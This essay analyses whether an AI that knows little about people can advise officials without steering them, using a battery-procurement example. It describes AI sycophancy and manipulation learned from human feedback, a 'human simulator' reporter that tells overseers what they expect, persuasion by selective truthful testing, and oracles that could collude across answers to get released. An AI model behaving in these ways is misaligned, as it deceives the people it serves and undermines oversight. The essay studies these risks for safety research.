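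Winsberg also thinks that experts can rarely separate their probabilities from their values. If you ask an expert whether you can cross the road before a truck arrives, the answer depends on both how fast the expert thinks the truck is going and how bad the expert thinks it would be for you to be hit. An AI that calculates its probabilities openly should do better, but its numbers will still reflect earlier choices about what to study. Winsberg has made this argument about climate models, whose builders put more effort into predicting droughts than into quantities that matter less to people. Parker accepts that such choices affect the probabilities but thinks Winsberg exaggerates the role of values, since modellers often include a process simply because they already have the code for it. A battery AI that simulated short circuits in detail and floods only roughly would have the same weakness,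 whatever the reason.

Vague words let an adviser steer the official's choice. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) found in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* that people who want to persuade use language strategically when they report numerical estimates. The simplest protection is to print the percentage or range beside the word. The official can then apply a different cut-off, but the number doesn't help an official who can't tell what a 5% chance of failing the standard would mean for a town.

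### Does the explainer have to care?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to work like a brain, makes the strongest claim for modeling the reader. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers an AI that supplies relevant information but has no stake in what people end up wanting. Byrnes likes much about this idea but rejects it, because the most important use of an advanced AI would be to discover surprising truths and explain them. An AI with no interest in what its listeners end up believing would produce explanations that nobody could follow. Byrnes wants something closer to a blunt, enthusiastic expert who notices when people are confused and finds clearer ways to explain things. On this view, a brain-like AI can't explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands.

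Taking that kind of care means optimising what someone believes, and Byrnes accepts that beliefs and desires are hard to separate, which is why counsel is so hard to distinguish from manipulation. But Byrnes is mainly thinking of AI that explains how to make still more powerful AI safe, where the ideas may be very strange, whereas most of what an official needs to know about a battery is ordinary.

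Textbooks, maps and data sheets show that an explainer needn't model each reader. A chemistry textbook teaches students its author never met. But the author had a typical student in mind, and probably rewrote the passages that confused earlier classes. The author used knowledge of how students understand chemistry to write the book, even though the finished book contains no model of its readers.

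A science-only AI could rely on the same division of labour. A committee could design a standard battery data sheet, test it on officials and fix the lines they misread. The committee might replace "lifetime" with "charge held after 5, 10 and 20 years". The AI would only have to fill in the figures. Designing the sheet takes the committee's time. Everyone gets the same page, so it will bore a chemist and may still confuse a newly elected minister. The sheet also fails if it has no line for the important fact. For example, a count of fires would miss toxic gas.

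### Letting the reader ask

Follow-up questions can catch some of what a standard page misses. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a planning system that answers such questions. The user asks why the plan does one thing and not another, and the system treats the question as an extra constraint on the problem. It can then find the best plan that obeys the constraint and compare it with the original plan.

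Suppose the official in the forty-assumption case asks, "Why not A?" The AI works out the total for A and puts it next to the total for B, item by item. The official sees no refill in B's column, asks about it, and learns that the electrolyte lasts for 20 years. Because the official knew their own beliefs, they could find the one difference that mattered with two questions, without the AI needing to know those beliefs.

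This works because "Why not A?" has an exact meaning in the AI's own calculation. The question "What will B do to the town?" has no exact meaning there, and it brings back the problem of the music collection. Questions also take the official's time, and an AI that stores them builds a record of what the official believes. The builders would have to delete that record after each session to keep the AI from learning a model of the reader.

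The biggest weakness is that people ask questions only when something puzzles them. An official who thinks "20-year lifetime" means a battery will work like new for 20 years won't ask about it, because that misreading fits everything else the official believes. The blind shoppers who didn't know that the sparkling water came in several flavours likewise had no reason to ask about them.

### Experts as interpreters

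The ministry could also have a chemist read the AI's full report and explain it to the minister. The chemist can follow all 40 assumptions, has met the minister, and may remember that the last minister misread "lifetime". Doctors routinely do this kind of work and, as Chakraborti and colleagues note, go into less detail with patients than with other doctors. Only the chemist needs to know what the minister will understand, though a separate explaining system might one day take over the job.

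Using an interpreter takes longer than using a data sheet, since a good chemist might need a week to interpret a report that the AI wrote in a minute. The minister also has to trust the chemist, who may prefer one battery and can slant the explanation as well as any AI could. Thaler and colleagues ran one of their experiments with academic researchers who reported economic findings to government policymakers, so the worry applies to real experts. But it is a familiar worry, and ministries can hire a second chemist to check the first. Neither chemist can write a thousand versions of a briefing to find the one that persuades the minister.

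Interpreters also need to understand the AI's report themselves. With patience, they can understand a report about a battery made from known materials. Deep Blue's search tree is much harder to understand, though a strong player can often find a human reason for a computer's move, such as a weak square or an exposed king. That reason may explain only part of the computer's choice, or may not be the one that decided it.

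### Concepts that no person has yet

Data sheets, questions and interpreters all depend on somebody who already has the relevant concept. Suppose the AI discovers that batteries fail early when a certain combination of 200 measurements passes a threshold. No data sheet lists this quantity, the official has no reason to ask about it, and the chemist has never heard of it. The AI can define it exactly with a formula of 200 terms, but the formula would explain very little to them, as Deep Blue's search tree would.

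People might be able to use the quantity without understanding it, because in much of science an experiment can take the place of an explanation. A laboratory could build cells on both sides of the threshold and see which ones fail. If the formula predicts the failures, the ministry can rely on it, much as people relied on thermometers long before physicists knew what temperature was. A chemist can likewise make Yudkowsky's protein and test what it does without following the argument for it.

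But an experiment covers only the conditions somebody thought to test, and nobody can watch a battery for 20 years before deciding whether to buy it. An official who must decide whether to put the battery in a colder region, or keep it running after a flood, needs some grasp of why it fails. And if the quantity affects something people would care about, such as what leaks into the soil, they can't tell the AI that the quantity matters until they have some idea of what it is.

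Someone then has to teach a concept that no teacher yet understands. A good teacher would look for a familiar idea to start from and guess where students will go wrong, a skill that a science-only AI lacks. Byrnes's claim is most convincing here. The AI might get around this by writing 20 different explanations, without predicting how anyone will take them, for people to test on students. The students would predict which new cells will fail, and laboratory tests would check their predictions. Explanations would be rewarded for helping students predict accurately, whichever battery the students went on to prefer. This would be slow, and if none of the 20 worked, the AI would have little information about what to change in the next 20.

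## When explaining becomes persuading

In that procedure, the researchers judge an explanation by how accurate it makes students. If they instead kept whichever explanation led the most students to choose battery B, the same steps would produce an advertisement, perhaps one with no false sentences. A reader who saw only the finished text might not be able to tell which standard the researchers had used.

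### What true statements can do

Economists have calculated how far someone can sway a careful reader by telling only the truth. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and must by law report the full result of any investigation, but can choose what to investigate. An AI that chooses which safety test to run on a battery can influence its readers in the same way.

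Suppose 300 of 1,000 battery designs are safe, and nobody yet knows which. An official approves a design if the chance that it is safe is at least 50%. Without a test, every design has a 30% chance, so the official rejects them all. A perfect test would pick out the 300 safe designs, and the official would approve 30% of the total. Now suppose the AI's goal is to win approvals, and it picks an easier test that passes every safe design and 3/7 of the unsafe ones:

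- All 300 safe designs pass.
- 300 of the 700 unsafe designs also pass.
- The other 400 unsafe designs fail.

Half of the designs that pass are safe, which is just enough for the official to approve all 600. Approvals have risen from 30% to 60%, although the AI reported every result truthfully. The official also knew how lenient the test was and why the AI chose it.

The official gains nothing from this test. Rejecting all 1,000 designs unseen would have been the right decision 700 times. With the test, the official decides correctly on 300 of the approved designs and all 400 of the rejected ones, which is also 700. Being suspicious doesn't help, because the official has already allowed for the AI's motive, but choosing the test would help.

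To set the test, the AI needs to know the official's threshold. The formula for the most approvals it can win is:

share of designs approved = share of designs that are safe ÷ official's threshold

| Official's threshold | Unsafe designs the test lets through | Designs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 of 700 | 60% |
| 60% | 200 of 700 | 50% |
| 75% | 100 of 700 | 40% |
| 100% | none | 30% |

Misjudging the threshold can leave the AI worse off than if it had used the perfect test. If the AI sets the test for a threshold of 50% and the official's real threshold is 60%, the designs that pass aren't safe enough, and the official approves none of them. But a persuader who expects to be slightly wrong can leave a margin. A test set for a threshold of 51% still wins approval for 59% of designs. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove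 that such a persuader nearly always loses little by being slightly unsure of the reader's preferences. The exceptions are cases where the result depends on how the reader breaks a tie, as with a recruiter who hardly minds whether a qualified candidate gets a short contract or a long one.

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies persuaders who know much less. If a persuader has no idea what the reader wants, no method works reliably. But a persuader who knows only how the reader ranks the possible facts, for example that fewer fires are better, can get an approval rate within 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, of what they would get if they knew the reader's preferences exactly. This guarantee is loose, since in the battery example it would allow the approval rate to fall from 60% to 23%, which is lower than with the perfect test.

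These results are awkward for a science-only AI, because it needs to know people's concerns to draw up a list of options, and a ranking of outcomes is that kind of knowledge. A ministry may also publish its threshold. If it tells the AI that wrongly approving a battery is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the threshold is 50%. So an AI could carry out the scheme without knowing any psychology. Withholding psychology from it is therefore not enough, and it must also have no goal that approvals would serve.

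### Petrov and the two texts

An AI that selects by content, choosing tests and texts for features such as accuracy and relevance, has no use for the official's threshold. Armstrong challenged this idea with a fictional case about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. In Armstrong's version, Petrov has decided not to report the warning when an AI asks whether he needs advice. He asks for documentation on computer malfunctions. There are only a few minutes, so the AI must choose which of two introductory texts to show him, and it can predict the result of each choice:

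- If it shows text A, Petrov will warn his superiors and may set off a nuclear war.
- If it shows text B, he will not warn them.
- If it says that it can't answer, he will warn them, because the conversation has thrown him off.

Petrov would have kept to his decision if the AI had never spoken. Now that it has, anything it does will determine what he decides, and it can predict which decision each action would lead to.

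Christiano replied that the AI should use Petrov's own standards for a good text. Petrov would want a text that makes true claims, gets to the point quickly and appeals to his sympathies only in ways he would endorse. He can't judge a text by the decision it leads to, because he wouldn't need to read it if he already knew the right decision. Christiano thinks the AI shouldn't reason backwards from the decision either.

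Armstrong answered that people's standards for texts are no more consistent than their other preferences, and probably less so. If text A is better by one standard and text B by another, the AI has to choose between the standards, knowing what each choice will lead to. If it ignored the outcome, chance or some hidden pressure in the definition of a good text would decide it. Armstrong would rather the AI considered the outcome openly.

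A rule can create this kind of hidden pressure without naming the option it favours. Suppose the ministry tells its AI to prefer short texts. The case for battery B fits on one page, but the case against it involves groundwater and takes ten, so the AI will favour B every time.

Christiano disagreed that ignoring the outcome leaves things to chance. People often work hard to get an answer right without first picking a conclusion and then looking for reasoning that leads to it. This seems right for questions that evidence can settle, such as whether a radar has failed. It is less reassuring when a person hasn't yet decided what matters, because there may be no right answer to find.

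Another participant pointed out that the difficulty comes from the AI's ability to predict Petrov. An AI without that ability could pick the more informative text, and the decision would be Petrov's. A science-only AI would be in this position, which is an advantage. But it also couldn't foresee that Petrov would misread that text and start a war, so its influence could still do harm even though it wasn't aimed at any outcome.

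### Honest answers and slow drift

Armstrong makes a broader argument in *The limits of corrigibility*. An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it helps its user and keeps the user in control. An AI could learn from examples to avoid tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. Armstrong thinks this achieves little if the AI can convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation. To detect this, someone has to compare the person's resulting beliefs and values with the ones they ought to have ended up with. An AI that made the comparison itself would have to work out human values almost completely, so it would need a very large human model.

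It is also unclear whose control the AI should protect. Armstrong's billionaire might be going senile and ask the valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. The valet could go by what the man wants now, what he would have wanted in his prime, or what he now believes he would have wanted.

Christiano instead proposes looking at what the AI is trying to do. A user could ask, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If the AI answers that it wants the user to believe something in particular, the user can object and the AI should stop. If it lies, further questions may reveal inconsistencies, and keeping up the lie would take increasingly brazen deception. Armstrong objects that a true answer can hide as much as a lie. For example, the valet could truthfully say that the aim is to help the billionaire write the best possible will.

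Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical problems of advanced AI, worries that an AI could mislead people without hiding anything. Suppose it offers to lay out the arguments about a moral question, but gives certain kinds of argument too much weight. It also works hard to make them easy to understand, which happens to make them very convincing. The user could ask any number of questions, get an honest answer to each, and still end up convinced of something wrong. The AI would then take its instructions from the user's new values, so nothing would correct the mistake.

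Small errors in the AI's briefings could add up. Suppose a minister starts by counting each fire as equal to $5 million, and every year the AI's briefing lowers that figure by 3%. No single briefing looks suspicious, but after 20 years the figure is about $2.7 million, even though the AI has used the minister's current number throughout. Random errors would partly cancel, but a lasting bias in the AI would push the figure the same way each time.

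Christiano agreed that the AI should follow the current user and that the user's values can change. The aim is for them to change in the way the user wants, though he doesn't expect any AI to remove the possibility of moral error. Compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and the decline of religion may have changed people's values more than AI will, in ways nobody chose. Dai replied that users may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies would decide much of the change. A science-only AI has no views on moral philosophy to pass on, but its choice of columns and units could also have a lasting bias. It would also be worse than a human adviser at noticing that the minister had changed.

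### Counsel and manipulation

Good advice changes minds as well, so a ban on manipulation needs some way to tell the two apart. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes reviews the attempts at a definition and finds none that would work for the kind of AI Byrnes studies. Put as questions, several of them run as follows:

| Proposed test for manipulation | Problem |
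|---|---|
| Does the person want something they wouldn't have wanted if the AI had done nothing? | Plain facts can also change what people want. |
| Did the AI push the person away from what they would conclude with unlimited time to reflect? | Nobody knows how to train an AI to aim at this, and the reflection may have no single result. |
| Did the AI have an unusually large effect by changing the person's goals? | Good counsel can have an equally large effect. |
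| Has the person stopped pursuing goals in inventive ways that an observer couldn't predict? | A brainwashed person can pursue an implanted goal very inventively. |
| Would people judge the conversation to be a bad one? | An AI could gradually shift what people judge to be bad. |

Byrnes traces the trouble to intuitions about free will. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. Most people would attribute the act to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's, and so call it manipulation. But even the choices people think of as free have earlier causes. Someone who could predict Ahmed perfectly would see a chain of causes running through him whether Bob lied or told the truth. The words people use for influence also express approval or disapproval. People who become good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership.

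If Byrnes is right, the idea of manipulation will restrain an AI less as it gets better at predicting people. That is a reason to keep an AI bad at predicting people, and Byrnes considers this option, comparing such an AI to an excellent engineer who is socially clueless. Byrnes has some ideas about how to build one but thinks it would be very hard to keep it that way, because a sufficiently capable AI would eventually figure people out on its own.

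A reader of the essay saw reason to hope that a definition exists. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by assigning smaller ones to different parts of itself. If a part working on one goal could take over a part working on another, the whole system would stop working. Any powerful AI must therefore have found a way to keep its parts from manipulating one another, and people might be able to use the same idea. Byrnes doubts that minds divide so neatly, because people who work on a small goal usually keep the larger one in the back of their minds.

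The lack of a general definition matters less if the rule is about how the AI picks its words. An auditor can ask whether the AI chose a page because of its predicted effect on the official without deciding whether the official's change of mind was good. Byrnes's objection that an explainer has to care what people understand applies mainly to strange new ideas, which most reports about batteries don't contain.

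### Learning from approvals

So far, the AI has sent messages without learning from the replies. If its builders train it on those replies, it can begin to choose messages by the effect they have, even if it started with no knowledge of people.

Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if an AI's goal depends on steps that involve its users, then by default it has a reason to influence them. An AI that takes instructions will predict more success when the instructions are easier to carry out. A battery allowed ten fires per 10,000 site-years is easier to design than one allowed three, so an AI whose goal is to meet the specification would benefit if its question led the ministry to relax it.

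An AI has to predict its users to act on that incentive deliberately, but training can produce the same behaviour without any prediction. Suppose an AI has two templates for its pages and uses each half of the time. Officials approve 60% of the designs presented on one and 45% on the other, although the designs are equally good. Each round of training makes the AI's use of a template proportional to its previous use multiplied by its approval rate. The ratio of the more persuasive template's use to the other's therefore grows by a factor of 4/3 each round. After ten rounds it is about 18 to 1, so the AI uses the more persuasive template about 95% of the time.

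The two numbers that set how often the AI uses each template now contain information about how officials respond, even though the AI never represented an official or reasoned about one. Training has therefore given the AI a very small model of people. Engineers do something similar when they keep the layout that officials approve fastest, but training does it automatically and can compare thousands of features at once.

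Language models have gone through something similar on a huge scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more common. One known result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

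Two experiments from 2024 showed that the problem goes beyond flattery. Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings could make models better at convincing people their answers were right without improving the answers. Williams and colleagues found that models trained on users' feedback could learn to manipulate the users who were easiest to sway while treating others normally. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that rewards of this kind can make language models indifferent to truth. The symptoms include empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A science-only AI's accurate tables would do least to prevent paltering.

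### Predicting what the reviewer will believe

Training on people's judgements can also corrupt an AI's factual reports. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, described this as part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report information it has when people can't check it. In the center's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the cameras will show, and it may also have information that a thief has put a screen in front of a camera. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding answers that match their own.

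Two different kinds of reporter could do well in this training. One translates the AI's knowledge into words. The other, called a human simulator, predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. They give the same answers whenever people can see what happened. When the thief's screen fools the cameras, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe, and the people watching agree.

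Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 batteries as safe or dangerous and get 50 wrong because they overlook an odourless gas. A truthful reporter agrees with 950 labels, while a simulator that has learned what reviewers overlook agrees with all 1,000 and so scores higher in training.

A science-only AI has some protection because it starts without the model of human judgment that a simulator needs. It already has the facts about the gas, so honest reporting should be easier to learn at first. But the 50 wrong labels are data about people, and further training rewards the AI for finding the pattern in them. If a laboratory measured the gas and supplied the labels, the AI would have no human blind spot to learn.

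### Does oversight teach an AI about people?

If human judgements carry information about people into an AI, human supervision seems to work against the plan to keep that information out. Garrabrant and Shah discussed this two years after Garrabrant's essay with Kumar. Shah began by arguing that an AI's task, rather than the source of its training feedback, determines how much it models people, so an AI that learned physics under human supervision would know mostly physics.

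Garrabrant replied that it depends on what the supervisors judge. They can grade results, such as whether a predicted reaction takes place, and those grades may have little to do with people. They can also grade the reasoning behind the results. Many safety proposals depend on this, because an AI can reach good results through reasoning that nobody would want. But there may be no neutral standard for good reasoning, so the grades will reflect how the graders think.

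Shah accepted this point after making a stronger claim at the start. Shah guessed that grading a physics AI's reasoning might multiply the human information in the system by ten, but admitted to making up that number. For a sales or marketing AI, grading would add perhaps 1%, since the task already involves so much information about people. On these guesses, supervision would change a science-only AI more than any other kind.

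Choices convey much less information than written comments, which supports Garrabrant's distinction. An official who picks one of five batteries conveys at most 2.3 bits. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so a 2,000-character page about why the AI's reasoning was poor conveys around 2,000 bits, as much as several hundred choices. An AI could therefore learn a great deal about its officials in a week if it collected their comments, but it would learn slowly from their choices alone.

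Garrabrant and Shah still disagreed about whether the benefits of supervision outweigh its risks. Without supervision, an AI has to learn to reason by something like evolution, and its reasoning may be alien and hard to follow. But supervision makes the AI's thoughts about people harder to monitor, because overseers can no longer treat every such thought as a warning sign. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk is greater and wanted researchers to study both, since few were working on AI without human models. Shah was more hopeful that overseers could catch manipulation, and thought the supervised approach was more than a hundred times as likely to lead to a workable plan.

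Shah and Garrabrant disagreed less about how long the protection might last. Shah thought an AI restricted to science could well be the safer choice while it was only somewhat smarter than people. He thought a vastly more capable one might seek more resources, find that people controlled them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on such systems forever either. Even Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing where possible.

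### How chatbots persuade

Trials with chatbots suggest which kinds of knowledge make an AI persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. Most of the models had instructions to argue for the position, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A model whose only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. In one of the trials, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

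Personalisation added very little. The researchers tried giving models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on these details along with age, gender and politics, and using the details to pick replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1 point.

Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence added much more, and those models moved people by 10.6 points. Some tactics based on psychology, such as reframing an issue to suit the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to persuade. Later tests suggest that the effect of facts depends on the model, since telling models to use them made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. Even so, the result is uncomfortable for supporters of science-only AI, because such an AI would be best at producing many relevant facts.

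Hackenburg and colleagues also tested selection by effect directly. They trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. For open models that had no other training in persuasion, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. For commercial models, which tend to write more similar replies, the gain averaged only 0.63 points.

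The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made no significant difference to persuasion and raised accuracy by 4.89 points. Searching for the message that would work best on the listener, however, made the chatbot more persuasive and less truthful. The false claims were probably a by-product of that search, since telling one model to make up information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

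Research since then has not settled how much tailoring helps. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes evidence on both sides, including a study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic details about its opponent. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) gave 407 people a fictional everyday decision they knew nothing about beforehand. Relating the message to their interests and background made it less persuasive, and so did a warm tone, but the two together made it more persuasive. An official learning about grid storage for the first time is closer to that setting than to a political argument.

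### Persuading without reading minds

Another experiment separates general persuasive skill from knowledge of a particular reader. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to pick a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like or dislike. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target will pick the persuader's proposal after learning two particular facts, but not after learning everything, so the persuader has to decide what to leave out.

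In half of the games, the researchers told the persuader what the target knew and valued. In the rest, the persuader had to ask or guess. The target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person acting on their own values. The persuader was either a person or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The table shows how often each won.

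| Target | o3, not told | o3, told | People, not told | People, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

o3 was ineffective at persuading the program unless it knew what the program knew and wanted. It did well at persuading people even though it rarely asked what they knew or wanted, with about one question every two games, and instead gave them many facts. The people were not simply gullible, since those with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have with the same facts. They also sometimes accepted a proposal that suited both sides when the program would have kept to its first choice.

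The jump from 43% to 94% appears to contradict the tiny effect of personalisation in the political trials. It comes from only 41 games and is no longer statistically significant under looser rules about which games to count. The settings also differ, because people who argue about immigration already have facts and opinions of their own, while targets in the game depended on the persuader for information they lacked. Someone who controls the facts can do far more with a list of what the other person knows and cares about. An official who asks an AI about 10,000 unfamiliar batteries is much more like the targets in the game.

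A science-only AI might well have such a list. The ministry tells it which outcomes matter, and a record of the official's questions shows what the official doesn't know. If the AI were also trying to sell battery B, it could use arithmetic alone to work out which facts to leave out, much as in the game. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think an AI is safe as long as it knows people's concerns and nothing about their psychology.

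The trials can't show how persuasive a science-only AI would be, because every model in them was trained on human text. When Hackenburg and colleagues withheld a person's details, the model still had information from its training about what people generally find convincing, which words sound trustworthy and how arguments about taxes usually go. The small effect of personalisation shows that a few facts about one person add little to this general information, but no trial tested a model without it. The same limitation applies to o3's success with people it had no information about.

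The trials also don't show how quickly such an AI would learn to persuade from approvals. A language model trained on human ratings already knows flattery and rhetoric that the ratings can reinforce, while a science-only AI would have to come across each effective feature by chance. It would also have much less data. Reliably telling a template that wins 60% approval from one that wins 45% would take about 170 decisions on each, or 340 in total. A single ministry that makes 30 battery decisions a year would need 11 years to supply them. If a company sold the same AI to a thousand such ministries and trained it on all their answers, they would supply enough in about four days.

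## Ways to ask without giving the AI a model of people

A company could keep a thousand ministries' answers out of its AI's training so that the AI couldn't learn from them how to persuade. But someone would still have to choose the columns, word the page and foresee how a minister might misread it. Researchers have proposed several ways for an AI to do this work while knowing little about people, or while gaining nothing from using what it knows.

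### Forms that people write in advance

Hospitals already use something close to the battery data sheet, called a patient decision aid. This is a pamphlet, video or website that states a medical decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) pooled 209 randomised trials of these aids for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions and 107,698 people, and compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

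| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate sense of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 |
| Choice that matched the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 |
| Decision left to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

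If 40 in 100 patients would choose in line with their values without a decision aid, the third result implies that about 70 would with one. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates confidence in this figure as only moderate, because few of the trials measured this outcome.

The trials are good evidence that a page prepared in advance can help people decide, but they don't show whether it works as well as an adviser who adapts to each person. Decision aids also supplement a conversation with a clinician, who may notice that a patient is confused, so a minister alone with a data sheet would have less help than most of these patients.

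The designers supply the model of how people think. *A systematic development process for patient decision aids* lists the steps that early standards recommended: find out what patients need to know, form groups to draft and review the aid, try it out on patients, and have outsiders appraise it. *Digital Patient Decision Aid for Antiobesity Medications* describes a Taiwanese aid that was revised three times during development and testing. Each test with users can reveal a misreading, and the correction stays in the aid. But testing varies a great deal. Witteman, Maki and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Development of Patient Decision Aids*, examined 283 projects, which ranged from minimal revision to many rounds with extensive help from users.

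Designers who know how patients read a page could also slant it. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) reports that by 2003 there was evidence that aids changed which treatments people had. Fewer patients had hysterectomies or operations for slipped discs once they knew about the alternatives to surgery. This was welcome if the aids were fair, but nothing required them to be, so researchers, clinicians and patients drew up international standards. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which 202 people from 26 countries helped to settle. It has seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten that are needed to reduce biased decisions, and 54 that might improve quality. Washington State has certified aids since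 2016 and gives clinicians who use certified ones extra legal protection.

A ministry could do the same for batteries. Its committee would interview officials, firefighters and people who live near storage sites and mines, then choose the form's columns, wording and defaults. For battery B, the AI would fill in $110 million, 3 fires, 1.5 hectares and 1,500 people displaced. The AI would need to know only the form's conventions, but the ministry would also have to decide in advance when the AI stops to fill one in.

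The main problem is that a committee can prepare only for decisions it foresees, and each one takes work. A hospital inventory in Ottawa listed more than 817 aids by October 2024, according to *Process for Rapid Co-development of a Decision Aid Prototype*. If a committee needs two months to write and test a sheet, it can cover six decision points a year, while an AI that searches thousands of designs could reach six in a morning. Committees also fall short of quality standards. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* checked 51 aids against seven essential criteria, and only 24 met them all. Most gave only a vague description of how patients had been involved, and none mentioned including disadvantaged groups. A committee could easily leave out the villagers above the ore in the same way.

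A language model could write the sheets faster. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* tests one that helps patients prepare for appointments about a childhood joint disease. Specialists found most of its output acceptably safe but rated its factual consistency and choice of treatment lower. A model like this also has the knowledge of people that the prepared sheets were meant to keep out of the AI.

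### A short list of answers

Limiting how much an AI can write limits its power to persuade. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. In their worst case, the oracle is extremely intelligent, escaping earns it the highest possible reward, and at least one message would get people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can't send that message because it can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe.

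Bits measure how much room this leaves. A choice among 8 answers carries 3 bits, while a 500-word page of English (about 3,000 characters) carries roughly 3,000 bits.

| What the AI may choose | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 8 batteries | 8 | 3 |
| Any 5 of the 49 batteries left by the filter | 1.9 million | 21 |
| A page of 500 words | About 1 followed by 903 zeros | 3,000 |

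The third row shows how much freedom an AI has when it draws up a short list, even if it writes no prose. A table of twenty three-digit numbers carries about 200 bits, but the AI can't use those numbers to persuade if a laboratory will check every one. It can steer people only through the choices that measurement leaves open.

An AI can still do harm with a choice that carries only a few bits. The AI that decided a vote by choosing which two of three batteries to show the ministers used 1.6 bits. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot became more persuasive by picking the best of 12 or more replies at each turn, and a choice among 12 carries about 3.6 bits. This worked because a language model had already written persuasive replies to choose from. The safety of a short list therefore depends on the answers on it.

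A thousand 3-bit answers together carry as much information as the page of prose, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require the oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer. Otherwise the oracle could increase its reward by sending answers that are each harmless but form a dangerous message when people combine them.

The same problem arises with two oracles. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before asking the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that releases both oracles.

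At a decision point in the battery project, the AI might send the number 3, and the official would look up question 3, "Would you pay more for fewer fires?" Engineers would have written all eight questions, so the AI would only need to recognise that cost and fires conflict in its results. After the reply, it would send the number of a battery. Nobody could wait 20 years to see how well that battery performed, so the engineers would have to base the AI's reward on a faster laboratory test.

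When an answer has no such test, Armstrong and O'Rourke let people judge it subjectively. For example, to learn which research project is most promising, people could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the oracle must know enough about people and their future reactions for this to work. A science-only AI should not be rewarded this way, because it would learn what people admire.

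The biggest drawback is that the AI can't report anything the list's writers didn't expect. If battery B gives off toxic gas during a flood and no answer mentions gas, the official won't hear about it. A ninth answer, "None of these fits, so send a chemist", would add less than a fifth of a bit. But the AI would still need a reason to treat the gas as worth a chemist's time.

### A separate translator

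An AI could also write a report of any length if the officials read only a translator's account of it. The translator could be a chemist or a second AI system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform particular tasks, instead of one agent with its own goals. Under that description, design and advice can be separate services.

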